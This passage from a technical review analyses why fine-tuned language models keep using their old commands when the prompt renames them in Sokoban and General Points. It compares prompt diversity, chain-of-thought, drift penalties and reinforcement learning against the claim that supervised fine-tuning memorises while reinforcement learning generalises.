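Training can reduce the 0.51 by making the four words more likely whatever the prompt is, without linking them to the command line. No training example penalises this, because they all have the same command line. The numerical prompt differs from the training prompt only in the permitted answers, so an update that makes "Up" more likely after the training prompt will tend to make it more likely after the numerical prompt too. Training therefore pulls the model towards policy B and nothing in the data opposes that pull, although this does not prove that training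 must end there.

*Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found a similar rise and fall in models from the Llama, Mistral and Pythia families fine-tuned on general instruction data. When the prompt contradicted what the models had learned in pretraining, their reliance on the prompt first increased and then decreased during fine-tuning, while their scores on standard benchmarks kept improving.

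Goyal and colleagues attribute the decline to training examples in which the prompt repeats something the model already knows. Early in training, the examples that do require the prompt have a high loss, so the model learns to attend to the prompt. Once it has learned those examples, it can reduce the loss further on the others by using its stored knowledge, and its attention moves away from the prompt. In Sokoban, a model that has learned its four commands no longer needs the command line in any example, though it still needs the board. This account fits the fall in Sokoban better than the rise, since no Sokoban example ever requires the command line. The early rise more likely comes from learning the puzzle and the answer format.

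Simply adding more examples that depend on the prompt may not fix the failure. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that such examples are rare in three instruction data sets, and suggests that models therefore learn to give the user's text less weight. But Goyal and colleagues still saw a decline when they trained only on the roughly 30% of one data set that came with context, so rarity cannot be the whole explanation. A model's ability to handle renamed commands depends on whether it needs the command line itself during training. When Lin and colleagues varied the mapping from one example to the next, most of the failure disappeared, which is the strongest evidence for their hypothesis.

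Answer-only training may also contribute to the problem. The Sokoban prompt asks for written thoughts, but the reference responses leave them out. Each example therefore trains the model to ignore one of the prompt's instructions, which could make it less likely to follow the others. The experiments do not isolate this effect.

Testing in the fake environment cannot distinguish policy B from a model that still reads the mapping but can output only the four direction words. Distinguishing them would still require the swap described in the previous section.

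Gu and colleagues saw the same problem outside puzzles, in a simulated online shop called WebShop. After they renamed the action "click" to "press", a trained agent kept writing "click", even though the environment listed the valid actions. Untrained agents almost never used the old names. Tajdini and colleagues found that replacing the names of the shop's two actions with synonyms cut a fine-tuned agent's reward from 78.9 to 5.5.

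### Why Qwen is different in General Points

Qwen's General Points results do not fit policy B. Its success rate fell from 0.61 to 0.23 on All-5 and 0.25 on All-7, but it scored only 0.01 in the fake environment, which would have rewarded it for using the old card values.

The hand from the first section with an ace, a 3, a king and a 6 shows what may have happened instead. If the king is worth 5, one solution is $6 \times 3 + 5 + 1 = 24$. A model that still counts the king as 10 writes the training solution, $10 \times 3 - 6 \times 1$, so it fails All-5 and passes the fake test. A model that uses the new value but gets the sum wrong might write $5 \times 6 - 3 - 1$, which equals 26 and fails both tests.

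Many of Qwen's failures could be of this last kind. If the hands in the two tests were comparable, about three quarters of its answers were wrong under both the new and the old values. In ordinary testing it got 39% wrong, so its arithmetic seems to have got worse when the numbers changed. Its success rate on the split with large numbers was 0.02 with the instructions unchanged, which supports this explanation. The different mix of numbers in All-5 and All-7 may have had a similar but milder effect.

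Arithmetic is probably not the only cause. Qwen's instruction validity was only moderate, so some of its responses must have had wrong card values or illegal equations. For example, it might have listed the king as 5 and then used a 10 in the formula. Such an answer fails All-5, and it would fail the fake test too if the scoring program also checked the list of values.

Jin and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-7B kept some of its accuracy when the card values changed. Between checkpoints 100 and 1,600, its accuracy under the training rule rose from 20% to 68%, while its accuracy with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 fell from 20% to 13% and never went below 11%. These scores are not directly comparable with those of Lin and colleagues, because Jin and colleagues used a tenth of the learning rate and their new card values included numbers above 10.

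The same Qwen model scored 0 on every renamed Sokoban split and 0.93 on the fake one, so the exception does not reflect a general strength of the model. The answer format may have helped, because listing the card values before the formula lets the model copy the new values from the prompt first, whereas a Sokoban answer is a single word. But Llama had to write the same list and kept using 10.

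## How can the test tell a change of instructions from a harder task?

Answer-only models also do badly when the commands stay the same and the puzzles get harder. The Qwen model that Lin and colleagues trained solved 98% of the original Sokoban boards, but only 64% with a larger grid, 35% with two boxes and 19% with both. In General Points, it solved 2% of hands that contained a number from 14 to 19. A sceptic could therefore doubt that the zeros on renamed boards need a separate explanation. Perhaps a narrowly trained model does badly on anything new, and a prompt that asks for digits differs more from its training data than a board with a second box does.

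One way to answer the sceptic is to test models that never trained on the old commands. Gu and colleagues did this with untrained agents, whose scores mostly changed little after the renaming. Lin and colleagues' experiments allow another way, changing the training data to see which scores change. If the two failures have different causes, some change in training should fix one without fixing the other.

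Neuropsychologists call this kind of evidence a *double dissociation*. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension. If each injury leaves the other function intact, the two functions must be at least partly independent.

Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, study visual awareness, but their logic also applies to the puzzles. Suppose that one quantity $q$, such as general skill at Sokoban, determines both the score on renamed boards, $R = f(q)$, and the score on harder boards, $D = g(q)$, and that raising $q$ never lowers either score. If one training method gives a higher $R$ than another, it must also give a higher $q$, so its $D$ must be at least as high. If a method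 does better than another on renamed boards but worse on harder ones, no such quantity can explain both scores.

### Two changes to the training data

*Prompt diversity* means varying the command mapping from one training example to the next and stating it in the prompt. For Sokoban, Lin and colleagues built a vocabulary of random words. In each example, they replaced Up, Down, Left and Right with four different words from it and stated in the prompt what each one meant. The board from the first section might come with "lamp means Up, river means Down, spoon means Left, cloud means Right", so the reference response would be "lamp". In the next example, the word for up might be "tiger".

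Policy B, which ignores the mapping, can no longer reach a low training loss. However well it plans, it cannot predict which word is right, so the best it can do with a vocabulary of $N$ words is give each one a probability of $1/N$. Its average loss is then $\ln N$, or about 4.6 for 100 words. A model that gives equal probability to the four words in the prompt has a loss of $\ln 4$, about 1.4. To get close to 0, a model has to find the right direction and also use the mapping.

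*Hammer* (2024) describes an earlier version of this idea for models that call software functions. In its training data, random strings replaced the names of functions and their parameters, so that a model had to rely on the descriptions.

In General Points, prompt diversity means training with several rules for the face cards. Some prompts make them all worth 8, some make them all worth 9, and others make the jack worth 7, the queen 8 and the king 9.

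The other change is to train on chain-of-thought, using the correct responses that Lin and colleagues sampled from Qwen3-8B. Keeping only correct answers does not guarantee good reasoning, because Sokoban has only four moves and a muddled argument can end in the right one by luck.

Unlike answer-only examples, chain-of-thought examples include written reasoning and come from a newer model that had already practised the puzzle. There may also be many more of them, since several of the 16 responses to a prompt may be correct. The experiments do not show how much each difference contributes.

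### Which failures each change repairs in Sokoban

Lin and colleagues report these success rates for supervised training:

| Model and training | Original | Numerical | Alphabetical | Random | Larger grid | Two boxes | Both | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answer-only | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Qwen, diversity | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 |
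| Qwen, chain-of-thought | 1 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Qwen, diversity and chain-of-thought | 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Llama, answer-only | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Llama, diversity | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Llama, chain-of-thought | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Llama, diversity and chain-of-thought | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0 |

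With answer-only responses, prompt diversity raised Qwen's scores on renamed boards from 0 to between 0.84 and 0.92. It did not help on harder boards, where Qwen's success rate fell from 0.64 to 0.53 on larger grids and from 0.19 to 0.09 on the hardest split. Llama got worse on two of the three harder sets.

These falls are less certain than the gains. If each split had 100 boards, a drop from 0.64 to 0.53 would be about 1.6 standard errors, which could be chance. The choice of checkpoint may also contribute, because checkpoints were chosen by their average score across seven splits, three of which have renamed commands. For the answer-only models, the renamed splits added nothing to the average, so the choice depended on the other four. For the diversity models, a checkpoint could be chosen for its scores on the renamed splits even if another one was better on harder boards.

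Diversity also reduced success in the fake environment to 0, as the frozen-prompt hypothesis predicts, but this is weak evidence. If the random words replaced the direction words in every example, the model never learned to answer "Up" and had no old commands to repeat. The command names on the original boards would then be new to it too, and both models scored 0.91 on those boards, about the same as with digits and letters.

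Unlike diversity, chain-of-thought training with fixed commands helped on most of the harder splits. It raised Qwen's score from 0.35 to 0.57 with two boxes and from 0.19 to 0.28 on the hardest split, but lowered it on larger grids. Llama's score rose on all three splits.

Comparing the two methods with each other gives better evidence than comparing either with answer-only training. In both models, diversity was better for renamed boards and chain-of-thought for harder ones, a pattern that a single quantity cannot produce. Averaged over the three renamed splits, Qwen scored 0.88 with diversity and 0.58 with chain-of-thought, while Llama scored 0.88 and 0.32. Averaged over the three harder splits, Qwen scored 0.32 with diversity and 0.46 with chain-of-thought, while Llama scored 0.26 and 0.47. These gaps are also larger than the falls discussed above. With 100 boards per split, Qwen's 0.33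 and 0.57 on two boxes would be about 3.5 standard errors apart.

This answers the sceptic, but it does not mean that a model has one part for reading commands and another for planning. *Systemic neuropsychology* points to a long-standing literature in which double dissociations arise in artificial neural networks that have no such separate parts. The Sokoban scores support the claim that a model's behaviour can be weak in one ability without being equally weak in the other.

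Even in behaviour, the test only partly separates a change of instructions from a harder task, because chain-of-thought also helped on renamed boards. The help was uneven. Qwen scored 0.80 with digits but only 0.22 with the mixture of symbols. Llama often went back to its old commands. Given the same numerical prompts, it solved 43% of boards when the environment accepted numbers and 32% when it accepted only direction words, which puts it between policy A and policy B.

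Combining the two methods gave Qwen at least 0.97 on every renamed split and its best scores on all three harder ones, though the best score on the hardest split was still only 0.40. Diversity had lowered Qwen's score on larger grids when the responses were answers only, but with chain-of-thought it raised the score from 0.53 to 0.74. This may be because an answer-only model has to plan the move and translate it in a single step, so learning to translate competes with learning to plan. A model that writes out its reasoning can do one after the other. Lin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

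### The same pattern in other tasks

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, made a cleaner comparison of training with and without written reasoning. They trained models on about 20,000 solutions to maths problems, then trained them again on the same solutions with the long thinking part removed, leaving only the final worked summary. The problems and the model that wrote the solutions stayed the same.

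| Qwen3-14B-Base | Graduate-level science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| With the thinking part | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Without the thinking part | 48.3% | 71.7% |

The thinking part helped greatly with hard questions from another field, but the version without it was slightly better at following instructions. Two other base models, Qwen3-8B and InternLM2.5-20B, showed the same pattern. The instructions in this test don't involve renamed commands, so the result supports only the general point that answering hard questions and following instructions can improve separately.

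Ren and colleagues also found that small models given the same chain-of-thought training data gained little or got worse. These models tended to copy the length of the reasoning without its useful steps, such as giving up a failed attempt and trying another. Scores outside mathematics often dipped early in training and recovered only after several passes over the data. A researcher who stops training early or uses a weak model could therefore wrongly conclude that written reasoning does not help.

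A model can also improve on harder problems while still ignoring a changed instruction. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver must work out who is who from what each person says, which gets harder with more people. If Ann says "Bob and I are both knaves", she can't be telling the truth, so she is a knave and Bob is a knight.

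Xie and colleagues trained models on only the answers to knights-and-knaves puzzles with a fixed number of people. Accuracy generally rose on puzzles with other numbers of people too, including larger ones. But accuracy was close to zero when the prompt reversed the definitions, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. Giving the two roles unfamiliar names did less damage, so the reversal is more like the swapped commands in the second section than like a plain renaming. Xie and colleagues suspect that the usual association of knights with honesty interfered. Their answer-only models also handled a change in difficulty better than those of Lin and colleagues, so training on answers alone does not always produce the weakness seen on harder Sokoban boards.

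### New card values that require new sums

General Points has splits that change the instructions and the difficulty together, which makes it possible to see what remains after one of the two problems is gone. These are the success rates for supervised training:

| Model and training | Original | All-5 | All-7 | Large numbers | Five cards | All-12 | Regular | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
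| Qwen, answer-only | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Qwen, diversity | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Qwen, chain-of-thought | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Qwen, diversity and chain-of-thought | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Llama, answer-only | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Llama, diversity | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0 |
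| Llama, chain-of-thought | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Llama, diversity and chain-of-thought | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0 |

Suppose a hand contains a jack, a queen, a king and a 4. If the face cards are worth 7, one solution is $4 \times (7 - 7 \div 7) = 24$. If they are worth 12, one is $12 \times 4 - 12 - 12 = 24$. The prompt states the value the same way in both cases, so a model that can read "7" from that line should usually be able to read "12" too. But the second calculation uses a number that the model never had to calculate with in training. It might list the cards correctly as 12, 12, 12 and 4 and then write $12 + 12 + 12 \div 4$, which is 27.

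With diversity alone, Qwen solved about 70% of hands on All-5 and All-7, but only 9% on All-12 and 7% on Regular. It must have used the stated values in every hand it solved, so reading new values was no longer the main obstacle on All-5 and All-7. It scored 3% on large numbers, where the face cards keep their original values, so unfamiliar numbers were enough to make it fail even when the instructions had not changed. Chain-of-thought raised its score to 85% on All-12 and 80% on large numbers, which suggests that the failures remaining after diversity training were mostly in the arithmetic. Lin and colleagues do not report instruction validity for these models on All-12, so misread values may also have contributed.

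Written reasoning helps with unfamiliar numbers because the model can try a combination, calculate the result and start again, whereas an answer-only model has to produce the whole formula at once. Ren and colleagues found that this kind of procedure can transfer to quite different problems. After they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on written attempts at Countdown, another game about combining numbers to reach a target, its score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 14.7% to 41.7%. Its score for following instructions fell slightly.

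The Regular split, which follows the rule of Chu and colleagues' out-of-distribution test, shows that a mixed test can hide an improvement in handling new instructions. Diversity raised Qwen's score on this split only from 0.06 to 0.07, while its score on All-5 tripled. Someone who ran only the Regular split would conclude that diversity had no effect on how the model handles new instructions. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, now treats poor generalisation after supervised training as a possible result of unfavourable training conditions, not necessarily an inherent limit of the method.

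However, the General Points results don't show the crossover found in Sokoban. For both models, chain-of-thought beat diversity on the changed instructions as well as on the harder hands. A single ability could explain these scores on their own, with All-5 as an easy test of it and five cards as a hard one. For answer-only training, Llama's fake-environment score contradicts that explanation, because it shows that the model could still solve the hands but used the old values.

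Diverse training also changes more things at once here than in Sokoban. New card values bring new sums, so the models practise a wider range of arithmetic. This may be why scores on the original hands rose from 0.61 to 0.78 for Qwen and from 0.71 to 0.82 for Llama. All-7 was also not entirely new to these models, because some training prompts made the jack worth 7.

### Penalties for drifting from the base model

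If fine-tuning destroys an ability that the model had at the start, limiting how far the model can move should preserve it. Lin and colleagues tried this without changing the training data, by adding a penalty to the supervised loss in one of two ways:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha\, \lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{ref}} \rVert_2^2$$

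Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before fine-tuning, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is its parameters, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model's next-token probabilities. The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared changes in the parameters. These runs used 5 passes over the data instead of 15, so the right baseline is the shorter answer-only run.

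| Sokoban, model and penalty | Original | Numerical | Alphabetical | Random | Larger grid | Two boxes | Both | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Llama, KL 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Llama, L2 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Llama, L2 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0 |
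| Qwen, none | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Qwen, KL 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Qwen, L2 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Qwen, L2 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0 |

A strong L2 penalty recovered much of Llama's ability to use new commands, but its success on the original boards fell from 0.92 to 0.77. A weak L2 penalty raised Qwen's numerical score from 0 to 0.67 without lowering its success on the original boards. No penalty came close to matching prompt diversity on all three renamed splits. Lin and colleagues conclude that the penalties also hurt performance on harder puzzles. That is true of Qwen, but Llama improved on all three harder splits with a weak L2 penalty.

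The KL penalty barely helped Qwen, possibly because it compares the two models only on the training examples. Those all use the original commands, so the penalty doesn't directly protect the model's behaviour when it has to reply with numbers. The L2 penalty restrains the model's parameters, so it affects behaviour on every prompt.

The published Sokoban results for the weaker KL penalties, 0.05 and 0.1, contain a probable copying error. All eight scores in each row are identical for Llama and Qwen, and two different models are unlikely to match on sixteen scores to two decimal places. The rows fit Llama better, because its fake-environment score would fall steadily as the penalty grows, from 0.90 to 0.33 to 0.13, whereas Qwen's would fall to 0.33 and then rise back to 0.88. The effect of a weak KL penalty on Qwen in Sokoban is therefore unknown.

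The penalties gave a poor trade-off in General Points. The weakest L2 penalty raised Llama's score from 0 to 0.17 on All-5 and from 0 to 0.25 on All-7, but lowered its score on the original hands from 0.71 to 0.56. Qwen's score on the original hands fell from 0.61 to 0.42, and its scores on All-5 and All-7 also fell.

### What a pass means after varied training

A Sokoban model trained with prompt diversity has never seen "1 means up", but it has seen thousands of prompts that assign an arbitrary word to each direction. That training taught it to look up each command's meaning in the prompt, and a pass shows that it can do the same with digits, letters and symbols. For a model trained on fixed commands, the same score would show that an ability from earlier training had survived thousands of examples that didn't require it. Ren and colleagues similarly distinguish retaining old abilities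 from acquiring new ones, and note that many comparisons of training methods measure only retention.

The habit may also be narrower than it looks. The mapping Lin and colleagues print for their diverse prompts lists the directions in the same order as all three remapping splits. If every training prompt used this order, training would reward the shortcut described in the second section, in which a model uses only a token's position in the list.

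Training on varied interfaces can leave a model with a shortcut of this kind. Tajdini and colleagues trained a model to choose between software tools with neutral names such as "function_01", so that it could not rely on the names. In one version of the training, they added a near-duplicate of a tool but never shuffled the list. When the request asked for the cheaper or faster of two equivalent tools, this model was right 70.8% of the time if the correct tool came first and 16.5% of the time if the worse tool came first. It had learned to choose by position instead of by description. They argue that varied training only requires a model to succeed on the variants it sees, so the model can keep any shortcut that works for all of them.

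Tajdini and colleagues' own remedy is to penalise the model during training when its choice of tool changes with the names. They applied it to the shopping agent from the previous section, whose reward had fallen to 5.5 when synonyms replaced "search" and "click". After this training, the agent earned 76.0 with the same synonyms, but its reward was still zero when each name suggested the other action. They therefore also translate all tool names into neutral ones before the deployed agent sees them.

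Lin and colleagues did not test their diversity-trained Sokoban models with swapped commands or a reordered list. Either test would require changing only a line in the prompt, and a model trained on random words would not necessarily pass.

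## Does reinforcement learning avoid the failure?

All the models that reverted to their old commands in the previous sections had learned by imitation. In January 2025, Chu and colleagues argued that imitation itself was the cause. Their slogan, that supervised fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises, started a dispute, and Lin and colleagues ran their Sokoban experiments in reply.

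### The original comparison

Chu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that accepts text and images, on demonstrations. They then trained one copy of the fine-tuned model on more demonstrations and another with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained both copies under one rule, with equal computation, and tested them under another. In V-IRL, the navigation task, the new rule replaced compass directions with left and right. In General Points, it made the jack, queen and king worth 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10 each.

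| Score under the new rule | Shared starting point | After reinforcement learning | After more supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-IRL, text only (steps correct) | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| V-IRL, with images (steps correct) | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| General Points, text only (hands solved) | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| General Points, with images (hands solved) | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |

The direction is the same in all four rows. But in text-only V-IRL, the model that both methods started from already got 80.8% of steps right with commands it had not trained on. Reinforcement learning improved an ability the model still had, while further imitation destroyed it.

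The V-IRL percentages are also hard to compare with the Sokoban scores. The commands for walking forward and stopping keep their names, so many of the correct steps behind the 91.8% involve no new command. The 1.3% looks too low for an agent that has trouble only with turns, probably because an episode ends when the agent has used up its two attempts at a step, and the printed routes begin with a turn. If the same limit applied in testing, an agent that kept answering "north" or "east" would fail at the start and never reach the forward moves it could get right. Policy B, which repeats its training commands, would therefore score near zero.

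In General Points, the gain from reinforcement learning was small and depended on retries. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts per hand, the improvement under the new rule was 0.48 percentage points with one attempt, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten. The reinforcement learning model had practised correcting itself after feedback, whereas the supervised model had trained on single correct answers. To check whether this explained the difference, they added mistakes and feedback to the demonstrations. The supervised model still got worse under the new rule, and they concluded that memorisation comes from supervised training itself, not from the data.

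The check does not fully support that conclusion. The new demonstrations varied the mistakes but apparently kept the same card values, so training still did not require the model to use the line that states them. When Lin and colleagues varied that line, supervised models learned to use it.

### The reply

Lin and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on their own two models, again with only the canonical commands. The base models earned too little reward to learn from, so they first received 10 updates of supervised training on chain-of-thought data. These are the resulting success rates in Sokoban:

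| Model | Original | Numerical | Alphabetical | Random | Larger grid | Two boxes | Both | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Llama | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |

On renamed boards, both models scored higher than answer-only training (0) and lower than supervised training with prompt diversity and chain-of-thought (at least 0.95). Lin and colleagues conclude that supervised training can match or surpass reinforcement learning with the right data.

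Neither comparison isolates the training method. The reinforcement learning models had seen reasoning traces and wrote out their reasoning, but the answer-only models did neither. The models with prompt diversity had practised with thousands of different mappings, compared with one for the reinforcement learning models. A fairer comparison is between reinforcement learning and supervised chain-of-thought training with the same fixed commands.

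For Qwen, the reinforcement-learning model did slightly better than the supervised model, averaging 0.67 against 0.58 over the three renamed splits. Its lead comes entirely from the Random split, where it scored 0.55 and the supervised model scored 0.22. The supervised model was slightly ahead over the other two splits together. For Llama, the supervised model had the higher average, 0.32 against 0.19.

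Llama's result is weaker evidence about renaming than it seems, because its reinforcement learning run solved only 43% of ordinary boards. A model that often fails with familiar commands will also often fail with new ones, even if it reads them correctly. Both models kept a larger share of their ordinary-board score after renaming when trained with reinforcement learning than with supervised chain-of-thought training. Qwen kept 74% compared with 58%, and Llama kept 43% compared with 32%. These ratios are rough, since the boards that a weak model can solve are probably the easy ones.

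Lin and colleagues showed Llama the Sokoban board as a grid, which may have limited its performance. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Sokoban with reinforcement learning. They saw no meaningful improvement when the prompt showed the board as a grid of symbols, so they listed the coordinates of the walls, boxes and player instead. In General Points, where this problem does not arise, Lin and colleagues' Llama model scored 0.92 on the original hands, 0.87 on All-5 and 0.83 on All-7. Supervised chain-of-thought training did better on the last two splits, scoring 0.91 and 0.93.

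Reinforcement learning's advantage is clearest in the fake environment, which accepts only the old commands. Llama solved 32% of those boards after supervised chain-of-thought training and none after reinforcement learning. So after reinforcement learning it had not simply gone back to the old commands, although it could have mixed old and new ones within an episode, which would fail both tests. Instruction validity would show whether it did, but Lin and colleagues report it only for supervised training.

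The supervised chain-of-thought models also depended on reinforcement learning, because the Qwen3-8B model that wrote their reasoning traces had learned the puzzles that way. The experiment shows that a model can learn from such traces by imitation, but the model that wrote them still had to be trained.

### Why rewards might protect the ability to read commands

One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, making some more likely than others, whereas demonstrations can train it to use wording it would rarely have chosen. Lin and colleagues cite *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which found that models trained with reinforcement learning stay closer to the base model and forget less. Instruction-tuned base models can usually follow a new command line, so staying close to the base model should help preserve that ability.

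Reinforcement learning also stops pushing once the model succeeds. Lin and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If all the responses earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the prompt has no effect. With eight responses and a 95% chance of success for each, all eight succeed about 66% of the time. Supervised training, by contrast, keeps raising the probability of the reference answer even when the model would nearly always have given it.

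However, none of this requires the model to read the mapping. Suppose the reward is 1 for the right direction word and 0 for anything else. With $V$ again standing for the four direction words, $c_0$ for the training mapping and $a^*$ for the right word on board $s$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \pi_\theta(V \mid c_0, s) \times \pi_\theta(a^* \mid V, c_0, s).$$

If the model ends its response with one of the four words 60% of the time, and half of those words are right, its average reward is 0.3. Increasing the 60% to 90% raises the average to 0.45, even if the model learns nothing about the board or the command line. So a reward under a fixed mapping also encourages the habit of answering in the old words, and policy B can earn the maximum reward.

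In the Sokoban runs, the reward was unusually close to imitation. Lin and colleagues gave 1 point when the model's move matched the expert's and 0.1 when it did not match but was in the right format. They set the penalty for drifting from the base model to zero, so no term in the objective kept the model near its starting point. The learning rate was a tenth of the rate used in supervised training, which might explain part of any difference in drift.

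The starting point probably matters too. In answer-only training, instruction validity started high and then fell quickly. Ten warm-up updates may have been too few to cause the same drop, so reinforcement learning may have begun while the model still read the command line. Lin and colleagues report no scores with renamed actions for the warm-up checkpoint, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning strengthened this ability or gradually weakened it.

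Chu and colleagues tested the opposite case in V-IRL with images by applying reinforcement learning to a heavily overfitted checkpoint that got less than 1% of steps right with the new commands. It did not recover. The formula above predicts this result, though they treat it as a corner case. A model that has become policy B already receives the full reward for its choice of words, so the reward provides no signal to change that choice.

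### Can reinforcement learning repair the damage?

Jin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can sometimes avoid the failure. They repeated the comparison on General Points, navigation and a matrix task, and the final reinforcement learning models again beat the final supervised ones under changed rules. But on each task, an earlier supervised checkpoint had done better than the reinforcement learning model. They therefore describe the model as forgetting during supervised training and recovering part of what it had lost during reinforcement learning.

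This weakens the slogan, but early stopping is still not an easy alternative. Finding the best checkpoint requires testing under the new rule, because the ordinary loss and test accuracy keep improving after that checkpoint. The highest point of a fluctuating curve is also usually due partly to luck.

Jin and colleagues started reinforcement learning from many points along the supervised run to see when recovery is possible. With Llama on General Points, this training raised accuracy under the new card values only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200. They attribute these limits to the rewards, because PPO needs a mixture of successes and failures. In their experiments, it worked when the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of ordinary hands at the start.

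They also suggest that reinforcement learning helps because many puzzles have several solutions. For an ace, a 3, a king worth 10 and a 6, both $10 \times 3 - 6 \times 1$ and $10 \times 3 \times 1 - 6$ make 24. Supervised training favours whichever formula is in the data, while reinforcement learning rewards either one. This could well improve a model's arithmetic, but it does not explain why the model would start reading the king's new value in the instructions. General Points tests arithmetic and instruction reading together, so the recovery may not come from better instruction reading at all.

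Another of their experiments gives some reason to doubt that it is. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and tested it on six benchmarks outside mathematics.

| Score | Best supervised checkpoint | End of supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six benchmarks | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Following instructions (one of the six) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |

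The average nearly recovered, but the score for following instructions hardly changed. A smaller Qwen model regained only 1.1 of the 6.8 points it had lost on the instruction-following benchmark. That benchmark tests instructions about things like the format of a response, not renamed actions, but it is closer to command-line use than a test of general knowledge is.

### Later work on the slogan

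Most of the later debate is about transfer from one subject to another, usually from mathematics to science or general reasoning. The studies in this debate do not rename commands, so they are evidence about the slogan but only indirect evidence about the Sokoban failure.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that the usual comparison gives reinforcement learning more data. In their set-up, the model generated eight responses to each maths problem during reinforcement learning, but received only one correct answer per problem in supervised training. Qwen2.5-7B transferred better to twelve general reasoning tasks after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. When they matched the total number of responses at about 138,000, supervised training did as well as reinforcement learning. It did better still when 90% of the responses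 came from the model already trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B. As in the Sokoban study, the best supervised data came largely from a model trained by reinforcement learning.

Answer format may explain some of the gap that Hou and colleagues began with. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7%, while the model trained only on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1%. Guessing would give a far higher score than 1.1%, so the second model's answers were probably often in a form the scoring program could not use.

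Ren and colleagues (ICML 2026) argue that the slogan depends on particular experimental conditions, such as the lack of long reasoning traces in Chu and colleagues' training data. In one comparison, Ren and colleagues fixed the number of updates at 640 and found that eight passes over 2,500 worked maths solutions transferred better than one pass over 20,000. Repetition is therefore not harmful in itself, but longer training would not obviously help a model with a frozen command line, because every extra pass repeats the same four words.

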